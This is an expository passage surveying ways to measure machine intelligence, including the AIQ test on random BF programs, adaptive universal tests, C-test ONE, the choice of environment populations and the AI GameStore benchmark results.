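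In machine learning, simple methods take less computing and can make better predictions on new data, but the arguments for using them do not assume that the truth is simple. An evaluator who weights environments by simplicity needs a different argument, about which environments an agent is likely to face.

Everitt and colleagues give the best defence of favouring simple problems. If all we know about a problem is that a computer program produced it, they consider it natural to treat the program as a series of coin tosses, which makes simple problems more likely. This gives "simple" an exact meaning and does not favour any particular kind of pattern. But it still assumes that problems arise as if someone had written their programs at random, and the probabilities depend on the machine that runs the programs. The argument justifies a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the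 problems, but evaluators usually know a good deal about where an agent will work.

Dominitz and Manski discuss two ways of making decisions without weights. One is to choose the option with the best worst case. The other is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what an option yields in an environment and what the best option would have yielded there.

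Neither worst-case reward nor maximum regret can rank policies over all computable environments. Some environments never give a reward, so every policy has a worst-case reward of zero. Maximum regret fails because other environments work like combination locks. Suppose an environment shows nothing and gives a total reward of 1 only to an agent that enters the right sequence of 20 left and right pulls. There are about a million such sequences, so any policy, even a random one, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of entering the sequence it is least likely to choose. If that sequence is the right one, the policy's regret is at least 0.999999. Longer sequences bring every policy's maximum regret arbitrarily close to 1.

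Both methods therefore need a smaller class of environments. This fits Dominitz and Manski's view that intelligence lies mainly in the ability to specify a realistic set of possible environments. Choosing too small a set means treating guesses as knowledge, and choosing too large a set means ignoring credible information.

### Hibbard's levels of environments

Hibbard addresses the concentration of weight by setting a minimum and a maximum size for the environments. In the finite-state version, the evaluator includes all machines with between L and H states, chooses a share of the weight for each size, and divides that share equally among the machines of that size. The minimum stops a handful of tiny machines from dominating the score. The maximum makes the class finite, so larger machines can count for more than smaller ones.

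With two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and nothing else to observe, the number of possible machines grows from 256 with two states to about 10²⁶ with ten. But if the machines never repeat a state, weighting those of the same size equally brings back the no-free-lunch result. Hibbard therefore revises the proposal to describe the environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, again with a minimum and a maximum length. He wants the language to work with numbers because short numerical programs, like much of the physical world, tend to respond in similar ways to similar actions. He chooses this bias deliberately, since he thinks a useful measure depends on how well its weights reflect our world.

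In 2011 Hibbard also proposed a measure that uses a hierarchy of environments instead of weights. The agent plays a prediction game against opponents that try to be unpredictable. Hibbard arranges the opponents in levels, according to how quickly their computing time may grow as the game goes on. The agent's score is the highest level up to which it learns to predict every opponent. Success against easy opponents cannot make up for failure against harder ones, and the scale has no upper limit. But someone has to set the boundaries between levels, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

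### Environments as voters

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander compares the intelligence of two agents without giving them numerical scores. He treats environments as voters. Each one votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. A lead of 10,000 points counts no more than a lead of 0.00001, so changing the scale of the rewards does not affect the comparison.

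Counting infinitely many votes is difficult, so Alexander borrows a result from the theory of elections. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options and a finite number of voters, any voting method that meets two plausible conditions makes one voter a dictator. The conditions are that a unanimous preference must prevail, and that the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how voters rank those two. With infinitely many voters, some methods meet both conditions without a dictator.

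Each of these methods corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of voters that win when they agree. The list must follow four rules:

- The empty set does not win.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
- If a set does not win, all the voters outside it together do.

The third rule makes the comparison consistent. If agent A beats B in one winning set and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share, and those shared environments also form a winning set. To avoid a dictator, Alexander uses a "free" ultrafilter, in which no single environment wins alone. The rules then imply that no finite set wins either, so a few simple environments cannot determine the outcome the way they can under the universal measure.

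However, this approach still requires a choice like the choice of weights. Suppose that in an endless list of environments, every even-numbered one works like world L and every odd-numbered one like world R. Under the fourth rule, either the even or the odd environments must determine the ranking, but the four rules don't settle which. If the even ones do, "always left" beats "always right" and ties with the learner, whereas if the odd ones do, "always right" comes first and "always left" last.

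Alexander's comparison also undervalues versatility. He considers an agent that uses its first observation to choose whether to act like agent A or agent B, and proves that this combined agent always ties with one of them, however well the two complement each other.

Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters rank agents differently, and suggests that they may measure different kinds of intelligence. But nobody can use the method on real agents, because it requires a free ultrafilter. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that no one can specify one explicitly.

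## Drawing a random sample from all programs

The universal intelligence measure adds up an agent's rewards over every computable environment, so nobody can compute it. An evaluator can still estimate it by writing programs at random, running each one as an environment and averaging the agent's results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a test built this way, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

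### Random programs as environments

In most programming languages, a random string of characters is almost never a valid program. Legg and Veness therefore chose BF, a tiny language in which any string of instructions is valid. BF has eight instructions, which operate on a row of memory cells. Two move one cell left or right, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, one reads a number from the input, one writes a number to the output, and two brackets mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which puts a random number in the current cell, so that environments can involve chance.

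At each step, the test puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on the input and runs the program. The first number the program writes is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the second is the observation. For example, the program `,..` reads the latest action and writes it out twice. If the only numbers are 0 and 1, this program is a lever world in which action 1 always earns 100 and action 0 always earns −100.

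An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign. In the example, this swaps the levers and so turns world L into world R. Legg and Veness added the bit so that an agent that acts at random scores zero on average, but any policy that ignores its rewards also averages zero, because it behaves the same way in both versions of a program and its rewards cancel out. "Always left", every other fixed sequence and every rule that responds only to observations therefore have an AIQ of zero, and a policy can score higher only by using its rewards to learn which actions are better.

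### Why the explicit weight disappears

The universal measure multiplies each value by 2 to the power of minus the environment's complexity. The AIQ is a plain average over N sampled programs:

AIQ(π) ≈ (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th program and V̂ is the reward that the agent earned in a single run. No weights are necessary because the sampling already favours short programs, and adding weights would count simplicity twice. If world L has a 3-bit program and world R a 5-bit program, 1,000 series of coin tosses will produce about 125 copies of the first and 31 of the second. World L therefore counts about four times as much as world R, as it does in the universal measure.

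Sampling changes the definition slightly. The universal measure weights each environment by its shortest program alone, while a random draw can produce any program that computes the environment. If an environment has one 3-bit program and two 5-bit programs, its weight under sampling is 1/8 + 2/32 = 3/16 instead of 1/8. The shortest program still contributes the most to that weight.

This saves the evaluator from having to find the shortest program. According to Legg and Veness, an earlier test, the C-test, needed over two trillion program runs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The drawback is that users of the AIQ know only the length of one program for an environment, not how complex the environment is.

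### Time limits and discarded programs

Some random programs never finish, so Legg and Veness allow each program 1,000 computing steps per action and discard it if it takes longer. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, partly because the test ends the turn when a program tries to write more than it needs to. Legg and Veness also delete instructions that cancel each other out, such as a move right followed by a move left, and discard programs that lack an instruction to read the input or write output.

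They also dropped the rule that an environment's total reward cannot exceed 1, because nobody can check whether a random program obeys it. Instead, every run has a fixed number of steps, and all steps count equally. Discounting later rewards would also have kept the total finite, but it would have given the least weight to the final steps, when the agent has learned the most.

These decisions make the test runnable but change what it estimates. The AIQ averages an agent's performance over BF programs that respond quickly, so performance in slow environments doesn't affect it.

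### How many programs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sample size that works whatever the distribution of scores. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and the evaluator draws n environments independently, the chance that the sample average misses the true average by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, so the evaluator needs 738 environments.

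| Largest error (95% confidence) | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |

The formula does not include the size of the class, so an infinite class needs no larger a sample than a class of a million environments. The universal class is therefore hard to test for reasons other than its size. One run per environment is enough, even if chance affects the result, because each run in a newly drawn environment gives an independent estimate of the same average. With a fixed number of runs, trying new environments is better than repeating old ones.

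The figure of 738 is also a worst case. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual normal approximation gives a sample size of only 62.

However, the guarantee holds only for independent draws, and 738 tasks on one copy of a website are not independent draws from the world's websites. It also covers only the population that the evaluator samples from. A larger sample of BF programs gives a more precise average for BF programs, but it can't show whether BF was a sensible choice.

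The inequality also concerns only the average. If one environment in 1,000 contains a disastrous trap, a sample of 738 has about a 48% chance of containing no such environment. The inequality applies to a single agent that its developers finished before the draw. For the guarantee to hold for 100 agents at once, an evaluator needs 1,659 environments. If developers tune an agent on the sampled environments, the guarantee no longer applies to its score on them.

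### Getting more from each run

Legg and Veness used several methods to reduce the random error without running more programs. One was to divide the programs into groups by length and by the instruction patterns they contained, and to sample more from groups whose scores varied more. This made the test about four times as efficient. Suppose short programs make up 40% of the total and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, while long programs make up 60% and have a standard deviation of 40. Multiplying each group's share by its standard deviation gives an ideal sampling ratio of 4 to 24, so the short programs get only about 14% of the runs. The evaluator averages each group separately and combines the averages in the groups' true proportions, so the unequal sampling does not bias the result.

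They also ran each program twice, once with each setting of the sign bit. For an agent that acts at random, the two results nearly cancel. For the other agents, the gain was usually less than a factor of 1.5.

To compare two agents, Legg and Veness tested both on the same programs, because otherwise one agent might win just by drawing an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so it falls when the agents tend to do well on the same programs.

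### What the AIQ found

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random picks its actions at random. Freq ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, which estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. HLQ(λ) is a variant that sets its learning rate automatically. The most advanced agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

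In the main experiment, the programs used five different symbols. Each agent played 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which played fewer because it needs far more computation. Random scored zero, as intended. In runs of 100,000 steps, the others ranked in the expected order, with Freq lowest, followed by Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Shorter runs lowered every positive score but changed the ranking only for MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated agent, which learns slowly and needs long runs to come first.

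Legg and Veness then varied the test by using 2, 10 and 20 symbols, enlarging the observations, swapping the order of reward and observation in the output, discounting later rewards and raising the computing limit. The results stayed qualitatively the same, although agents took longer to learn when there were more symbols. When they changed MC-AIXI itself, more simulation steadily raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

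These checks show that the ranking does not depend on small details of BF, but the theorems still show that contrived reference machines can reverse almost any ranking. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have only one data point, though they find it encouraging that the first machine they tried worked. They also tuned every agent except Random on the test itself, so those agents' scores are closer to their best possible performance than to their untuned performance.

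In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiments with the default settings and then with different numbers of possible actions and observations. The results for Freq, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) matched the original ones well, but the values for MC-AIXI differed, which makes the top of the original ranking less secure than the rest. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still judged the AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical intelligence test of artificial systems, while noting several known limitations. A 2023 workshop paper, *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, applied the test to a newer family of learning agents.

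### Complicated programs that need only a simple policy

An environment generated by a long random program can be complex but still easy, like the version of world L with a screen of random dots.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), give further examples, including an environment that is simple except after one particular sequence of n actions, which leads to a complicated part. An agent that chooses between two actions at random has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of getting there. With n = 20, that is about one in a million, so almost every agent would find the environment simple.

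Other programs do not respond to the agent at all. The BF program `,>..` reads the action, moves to an empty cell and writes its zero twice, so the reward is always the same. It still passes the part of the AIQ's filter that checks for both a read and a write instruction. With the sign bit, such programs give every agent an average of zero. If nine out of ten sampled programs were like this, a gap of 0.5 between two agents on the rest would shrink to 0.05 overall, and by Hoeffding's inequality, detecting it would take 100 times as many samples.

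Conversely, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that Go has very simple rules but is hard to play well. Hernández-Orallo's alternative measure of difficulty is the length of the shortest acceptable policy, but length alone is not enough. A short program could in theory play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but in practice it would never finish. Levin's Kt complexity accounts for this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt complexity is computable.

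### Reward-sensitive and balanced environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that works for humans, animals and machines and gives a usable result in limited time. They objected to sampling by simplicity alone because the same trivial environments would come up repeatedly. They estimated that about 16 environments of at most 4 bits would have 95% of the weight. The problem is milder in BF. Almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness kept had at most 10 symbols, but a substantial share had 20 or more.

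Their remedy is to admit only environments that meet two conditions. One is that the environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that whatever the agent has done so far, it can still affect its total reward within the next n actions. World L meets this condition with n = 1. A game that ends in an unavoidable loss does not, but the evaluator can fix this by giving more points for a later loss. The agent need not be able to undo every mistake. A wrong door may lock behind it permanently, as long as its actions on the other side still affect its total reward.

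Reward-sensitivity also excludes the environments used to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, in which a wrong action leads to zero reward forever. But versions in which the later rewards vary between 0 and 0.001 could still qualify. To exclude those too, the evaluator would have to require a minimum difference in reward, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention as an option.

The environment must also be balanced. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the expected total reward of an agent that acts at random must be 0 in the long run. If rewards were always positive, a fast agent could raise its total just by acting more often.

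A balanced environment can still favour a hardwired policy. In one example, a robot has three buttons, each beneath a cell. A white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells, in one of four equally likely arrangements. Pressing the button under the white ball earns 1, and pressing the one under the black ball earns −1. The white ball is in the first cell in two arrangements, and the black ball never is. Always pressing the first button therefore averages 0.5, while always pressing either of the others averages −0.25. Random pressing averages 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that looks for the white ball and presses the button under it earns 1 every time. Only a varied set of environments prevents a policy like "always press the first button" from scoring well.

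### A test that adapts and can stop at any time

A fixed set of environments is too easy for some agents and too hard for others. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let the level of complexity follow the agent instead:

1. The test starts at the lowest level of complexity and gives the agent a very short time, such as a microsecond.
2. It selects a balanced, reward-sensitive environment at that level that the agent has not seen before.
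3. When the time is up, it records the agent's average reward r, multiplies the level by 1 + r/2 and increases the time for the next environment by half.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the evaluator stops it. The score is the average reward over all the environments used.

An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 at level 10 moves up to level 14. If it then earns −0.5, it falls back to level 10.5. An agent does not benefit from dropping to easier levels on purpose, because a large drop requires large negative rewards, which count towards its score. Since the rewards also determine the level, two agents with the same average reward over the same number of environments finish at roughly the same level. For example, 20 environments with a reward of 0.3 each raise the level about sixteenfold.

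The evaluator does not need to know beforehand how fast the agent is. The time allowed grows from one microsecond and passes one second after 35 environments. A person is too slow to act in most of those and scores zero in them, so speed matters a great deal in a short test and less in a long one. Another version of the test counts steps instead of seconds, which removes the advantage of speed.

The test defines an environment's complexity using a form of Levin's measure, which combines the length of the environment's program with the time its slowest response takes. This does not reflect how complex a good policy is, so a high complexity level allows hard environments but does not guarantee them.

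### Q-learning against 20 people

A Spanish research project, ANYNT, built a prototype of a universal intelligence test. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), Insa Cabrera used it to compare Q-learning with people. Each environment consisted of connected cells, and two objects, named Good and Evil, moved among them in a repeating pattern. The agent earned a positive reward for sharing a cell with Good and a negative one for sharing a cell with Evil, so it had to predict where Good would go next.

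Twenty doctoral students, researchers and professors, aged 20 to 50, each played seven environments. The environments had 3 to 9 cells and lasted 20 to 80 steps each, 350 in total. Participants saw coloured squares and neutral symbols. Their instructions were to collect rewards, with no explanation of Good and Evil. Q-learning played the same environments separately.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the humans averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Twenty people is a small sample, but the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.05 for the human average minus the Q-learning average. A large human advantage on this test is therefore unlikely.

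Insa Cabrera counted this result against the test. Q-learning keeps a table of values for situations it has met and can do very little outside such exercises, so a universal scale should place university researchers far above it. The test seemed to work for each kind of agent separately, since scores fell as the environments became more complex, with correlations of −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for the humans. But a test that orders problems by difficulty for each kind of agent may still fail to measure both kinds on one scale.

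One could instead accept the result and conclude that people are not especially good at unfamiliar random patterns. Legg and Hutter allowed for this possibility, and Legg and Veness suspected that the patterns suited algorithms better than people. The experiment makes it hard to decide because Insa Cabrera had chosen Q-learning's settings from 400 combinations by running each on 1,000 random environments, while most of the people said they did not understand the exercises until about halfway through. Many also found the colours distracting.

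Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer other explanations in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. The environments were small enough for Q-learning's table to cover, Good and Evil did not react to the agent, and people could not apply what they had learned in one exercise to another. The prototype also did not adapt its complexity to the agent and had no way to stop early. The result is therefore evidence against this class of environments, and the adaptive design remains untested.

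In an earlier experiment with 300 environments of 10,000 steps each, Insa Cabrera included a hardwired policy that steps onto Good whenever it is within reach and otherwise moves at random while avoiding Evil. Q-learning overtook this policy only after learning for a long time. The policy did well because it was programmed to treat Good as the beneficial object. The AIQ's sign bit would have removed this advantage by making Good the harmful object half the time.

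### Sequences with a language model as the reference machine

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) revisits the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. In the original test, people continued sequences of letters generated by short programs. The test included a sequence only if no other rule of similar length continued it differently. For example, it excluded "a, b, b, c, c" because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

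The new version, C-test ONE, replaces the minimal programming language with a large language model. A "program" is now a hint in English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits depends on the probability that the reference model assigns to each word after reading the visible part of the sequence. A word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. The difficulty of an item is the length of the shortest hint, in bits, that enables the reference model to continue the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model uses. If the hint is 40 bits long and the model uses 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 50 bits. Difficulty therefore measures the solution, given what the examinee can see, rather than the length of the process that produced the sequence. Each extra bit doubles the time that a systematic search for the solution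 could take.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, wrote rules that combined recalled facts with transformations, such as the weekdays backwards interleaved with the months. It then ran each rule several times to check that its results agreed, and looked for rival rules. Finally, a small reference model had to produce the continuation with a hint. Of 151 items, 107 gave consistent results. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 71 of those had no close rival and 51 passed the final check. With Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning as the reference model, 32 and 38 items passed, respectively.

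Hernández-Orallo gave the items to 12 language models, which had to get the next five terms exactly right. The models' average success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 over the 51 items. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and their ranking there had a correlation of 0.76 with their ranking on these items. The table shows where the curves fitted to seven models' results pass two levels of success.

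| Model | Success above 2/3 up to | Success below 1/3 from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 bits | 182 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 113 bits | 168 bits |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 bits | 165 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 bits | 10 bits |

The hardest item has a difficulty of 380 bits, so the test can measure models stronger than the current strongest, although it has few items in that range. A model with 14 billion parameters helped to certify problems that much stronger models mostly fail. This works because checking a rule is easier than discovering it.

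But an item that no model solves may also be flawed. The hint and the answer come from the same rule, so the final check cannot rule out another reasonable continuation. That depends on the search for rivals, which Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out even though it was also one of the 12 models tested. The running time contributed little to the predictions, since the cost of the hint alone correlated at −0.78 with success. Even the improbability of the visible sequence, which does not take the solution into account, correlated at −0.68.

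C-test ONE also lacks two features of the universal measure. Its sequences contain no actions, so an agent cannot explore. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. Its items also represent a population that someone chose, rather than a random sample of all programs. Gemini selected the themes and filled a grid of items with zero to three recalled facts and zero to seven transformations, and the reference models learned largely from English-language, Western sources. Hernández-Orallo regards this bias towards human culture as partly convenient, because it makes the difficulty measure meaningful to people.

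## Representative of what: choosing the population of environments

Testing an agent on a random sample of programs in BF, the tiny programming language used in the AIQ test, measures how well it does on BF programs. Most people who buy or regulate AI agents would rather know how well they do at office work, driving or scientific research. A sample can only be representative of a particular population, so an evaluator who samples environments has to name that population.

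### Population, sampling frame and selection bias

The population is the set of environments the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, together with how much each one counts. Suppose an online shop wants to know how well an agent would handle its customers' requests next year. Those requests are the population. The shop can't sample them yet, but it can sample from its archive of requests that staff resolved last year. This archive is the sampling frame, the list from which the evaluator takes the sample.

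The archive leaves out customers who gave up halfway, and their problems were probably harder than average. Selection bias arises when an environment's chance of entering the sample is related to how well the agent does in it. If the agent handles 80% of ordinary requests but only 30% of the kind that customers abandon, which make up a fifth of all requests, its true success rate is 70%. A sample from the archive will give a figure of about 80%, and making the sample larger won't correct the error.

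In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik made a similar point about experiments on people. He complained that psychologists chose their participants carefully but gave little thought to the situations in which they tested them. He proposed "representative design", in which researchers also sample situations from the surroundings they want to generalise to.

In a 1944 study by Brunswik, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular intervals in her daily life over several weeks and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates followed the objects' real sizes very closely and the sizes of their images in her eye much less closely. A laboratory experiment might instead pair every size with every distance equally often, so that a matchbox a hundred metres away comes up as often as one on a desk. In everyday life, the things people look at from far away tend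 to be large, and people can use that regularity to judge size. An experiment that removes it may underestimate how well they judge size in everyday life. Brunswik's study was also limited, since it covered only the places where one student happened to go.

### Weighting environments by the chance of meeting them

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel built this dependence on surroundings into a measure of intelligence. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, starts from Legg and Hutter's measure but replaces its universal weights with two distributions, one over environments and one over goals. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its expected success relative to them:

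Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the probability of meeting environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the probability of having goal g there, and V is how well policy π achieves that goal. An evaluator who could draw environments and goals at random from these distributions would estimate Π with a plain average of V.

The choice of distribution can reverse a ranking, so we can't say which agent is better without specifying the distribution. Suppose two delivery robots work in a city with 25 icy days a year. The fast one scores 1.0 on dry pavement and 0.2 on ice, while the careful one scores 0.9 on both. Over the year, the fast robot averages 0.945 and ranks first. In a city with 120 icy days, it averages 0.737 and ranks second.

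Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version that divides an agent's success by the computing resources it uses. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object that "hyperactive" agents can exploit any such measure. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 with 1,000 units of computing gets 0.0008 per unit, while one that acts at random and scores 0.05 with a single unit gets 0.05, over 60 times as much. Schaul and his colleagues would rather give all agents the same time budget and compare what they achieve.

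A harder problem for the pragmatic measure is where its distributions come from. A company that keeps good records can estimate ν from data, but for a general-purpose agent ν is largely a guess about what people will use the agent for. Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, concede that measures of this type always depend on who defines the complexity measure behind the weights. They add that much of intelligence may lie in finding the right language for describing reality, whereas a fixed weighting takes that language as given. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, moves further from a single score. He holds that no number or list of numbers captures intelligence in general, and treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect of it.

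### Chollet's argument for a human scope

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzle tests, argued against universal measures in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In his view, intelligence is only ever general relative to some scope of tasks. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across that scope, given its built-in knowledge and experience.

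One of his reasons is the no-free-lunch theorem. If no method beats any other across all possible problems, an intelligent system must owe its success to assumptions that suit some problems better than others. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a set of dots on a page but bad at finding the longest one, though both tasks are equally easy to explain. Chollet attributes this to the kind of space people evolved to navigate. Goertzel and Monroe similarly observe that humans are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen.

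Legg and Hutter reply to the theorem by pointing out that their measure favours simple environments. They accept that a measure must favour some environments over others, but their reply leaves open why program length should decide which. Chollet chooses the range of tasks that people can do, partly because humans are the only example of broad intelligence available for comparison.

Chollet's choice does not produce a representative sample of human life. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, excludes reliance on language, trivia and large amounts of training data, and bases its puzzles on "core priors", basic knowledge that test-takers can be expected to share. People use language in much of what they do, but Chollet leaves it out to make the comparison fair, so that a system cannot win by having read more. The designers also craft the environments by hand instead of drawing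 them from a list. A high score is evidence of efficient learning in puzzles of that kind, and extending the conclusion to accounting or nursing requires a separate argument.

### Games as the population

Schaul and colleagues start from the universal measure and restrict its environments to games. They admit that any such restriction biases the test and makes it less general, but they think that using games sacrifices relatively little generality. Games vary enormously. The player may see everything or almost nothing, and players may act alone, against each other or together. Most games also have a score. Because people designed them for people to learn, beginners can usually make some progress and experts can keep improving. A computer can often run them much faster than real time.

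However, their proposed test draws from everything that can be written in a "game description language", rather than from the games people have made, and shorter and faster-running games are more likely to come up. Their definition of a game requires rules, outcomes of different value and an agent that can influence the outcome. They adapted it from an existing definition, deliberately leaving out the human player and the player's attachment to the result. The population is therefore still a set of programs, though the language is designed to favour games.

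The choice of description language greatly affects which environments are sampled. The language used in Stanford's General Game Playing Competition can describe a huge variety of games but favours board games, and a description of noughts and crosses in it takes two pages. In Ludi, a more specialised language, the description takes six lines, but Ludi covers only a subset of board games. Environments generated from random strings in either language would test planning over boards far more than reflexes or conversation.

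Schaul and colleagues expect the objection that most randomly drawn games will be meaningless. They reply that every agent fails the impossible games and every half-competent agent masters the trivial ones, so the interesting games determine the ranking. They are right about the ranking in the long run, but they overlook the extra runs needed to establish it, because uninformative games shrink the gap between agents' scores, as unresponsive programs do in the AIQ.

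### Whether a human bias is a defect

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of human bias, and each of these alternatives reintroduces some. Goertzel's distributions describe somebody's surroundings, Chollet limits the scope to what people can do, and Schaul and colleagues choose games partly because gamers care about them. An agent that excelled in seventeen-dimensional spaces would get no credit for it on a test that leaves them out. A test built around human tasks may also miss abilities that no human has, including some that matter to a safety evaluator.

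The universal measure also depends on a choice, because someone has to pick its reference machine, and a different pick can reverse the rankings. The bias is at least visible in a named population, since a hospital can judge whether "requests to hospital pharmacies" describes its work, while almost nobody can tell if a particular universal Turing machine is fair to an agent.

Whether the bias matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. A population of human tasks is the right target for finding out whether an agent can take over human work, but it cannot support a claim about intelligence in general. Even "human" may be too broad a label if the tasks come from a few countries or a single industry.

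### AI GameStore: from app charts to 100 games

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 19 February 2026) is the most developed attempt to sample a human population of environments. It proposes testing AI on "all conceivable human games", meaning games that people design for people. This population, called the "Multiverse of Human Games", includes games that nobody has invented yet, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. Hernández-Orallo, whose earlier tests drew on random programs, is a co-author.

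Ying and colleagues reject universal distributions because most of the weight would fall on games that humans would never build or enjoy. They argue that people design games as miniatures of real life and use play to prepare for it, so the games of all cultures together exercise nearly every human skill. This is the weakest part of their case. Games may also be popular because they are undemanding or hard to put down, and a good score across them would not by itself show that an agent can run a warehouse.

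Nobody can list games that don't exist yet, so the frame has to be much smaller. Ying and colleagues took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries (100 × 5 × 15 = 7,500 entries) and added the top 500 independent games on Steam, a store for computer games. They then applied a series of filters, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the last four in the table.

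| Filter | Games it tends to exclude |
|---|---|
| High place in a chart | Obscure games, playground and party games, sports |
| At least 10,000 reviews | New games and games for small audiences |
| Average rating above 4.5 out of 5 | Games that many players found frustrating or dull |
| Playable within a few minutes | Long role-playing games and strategy campaigns |
| Can be written in JavaScript with the chosen libraries | Large, detailed 3D worlds |
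| Progress can be measured as a number | Free building, storytelling |
| Needs little knowledge of the particular game | Poker and other games with a body of expertise |

One hundred games remained, about one in 80 of the original entries. Each filter has a sensible purpose, such as keeping the test affordable or the comparison with beginners fair. But no step selected games at random, so there is no formula for how far an average over these games is from the average over the Multiverse.

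The researchers then rebuilt the games, mainly to avoid copyright problems, incompatible platforms and answers that models may have seen in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description, automated tests caught errors, and the researchers played the result and asked for corrections until it worked. This took around half an hour per game. All the new versions use only the keyboard and allow pauses and restarts, so even a faithful copy may lose the need to aim with a finger or the pressure of a mistake that cannot be undone. Still, 25 people who compared the ten public games with their originals rated the mechanics as 86% similar on average, compared with 17% for unrelated games.

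In a later revision of the paper, Ying and colleagues compared descriptions of their games with about 345,000 titles from two large catalogues. Their games had close neighbours in 29 of the 31 largest genre families, but stories, simulations, real-time strategy and quizzes were underrepresented. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game requires each of seven abilities. Memory averaged only 0.2 and planning 0.95.

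### Scores in 2026 and how to read them

For the comparison with humans, 106 people recruited online each played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes each. That is only about 11 people per game, but other comparisons use far fewer. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 games, uses one person to represent "novice" humans and one to represent "experts".

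Seven models that can process images played every game three times. Because the models respond too slowly for real-time play, the software paused the game every second while the model chose its next five sets of key presses. In February 2026 the best score was 8.5% of the human median. The more detailed results in the revision give 8.26% for GPT-5.2, the leader (95% confidence interval 5.9% to 11.3%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.5%, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant.

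The models made practically no progress in 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human median in most of the others, so the overall score of 8.5% does not describe a typical game. The overall score is a geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of the 100 results, with any result below 1% counted as 1%. A model that scored 20% in 65 games and nothing in the other 35 would get a geometric mean of about 7%, while its ordinary average would be 13%. If the minimum were 0.1% instead of 1%, its geometric mean would be about 3%. The gap between models and people was large on any of these calculations, but its size depends partly on how the evaluators averaged the results.

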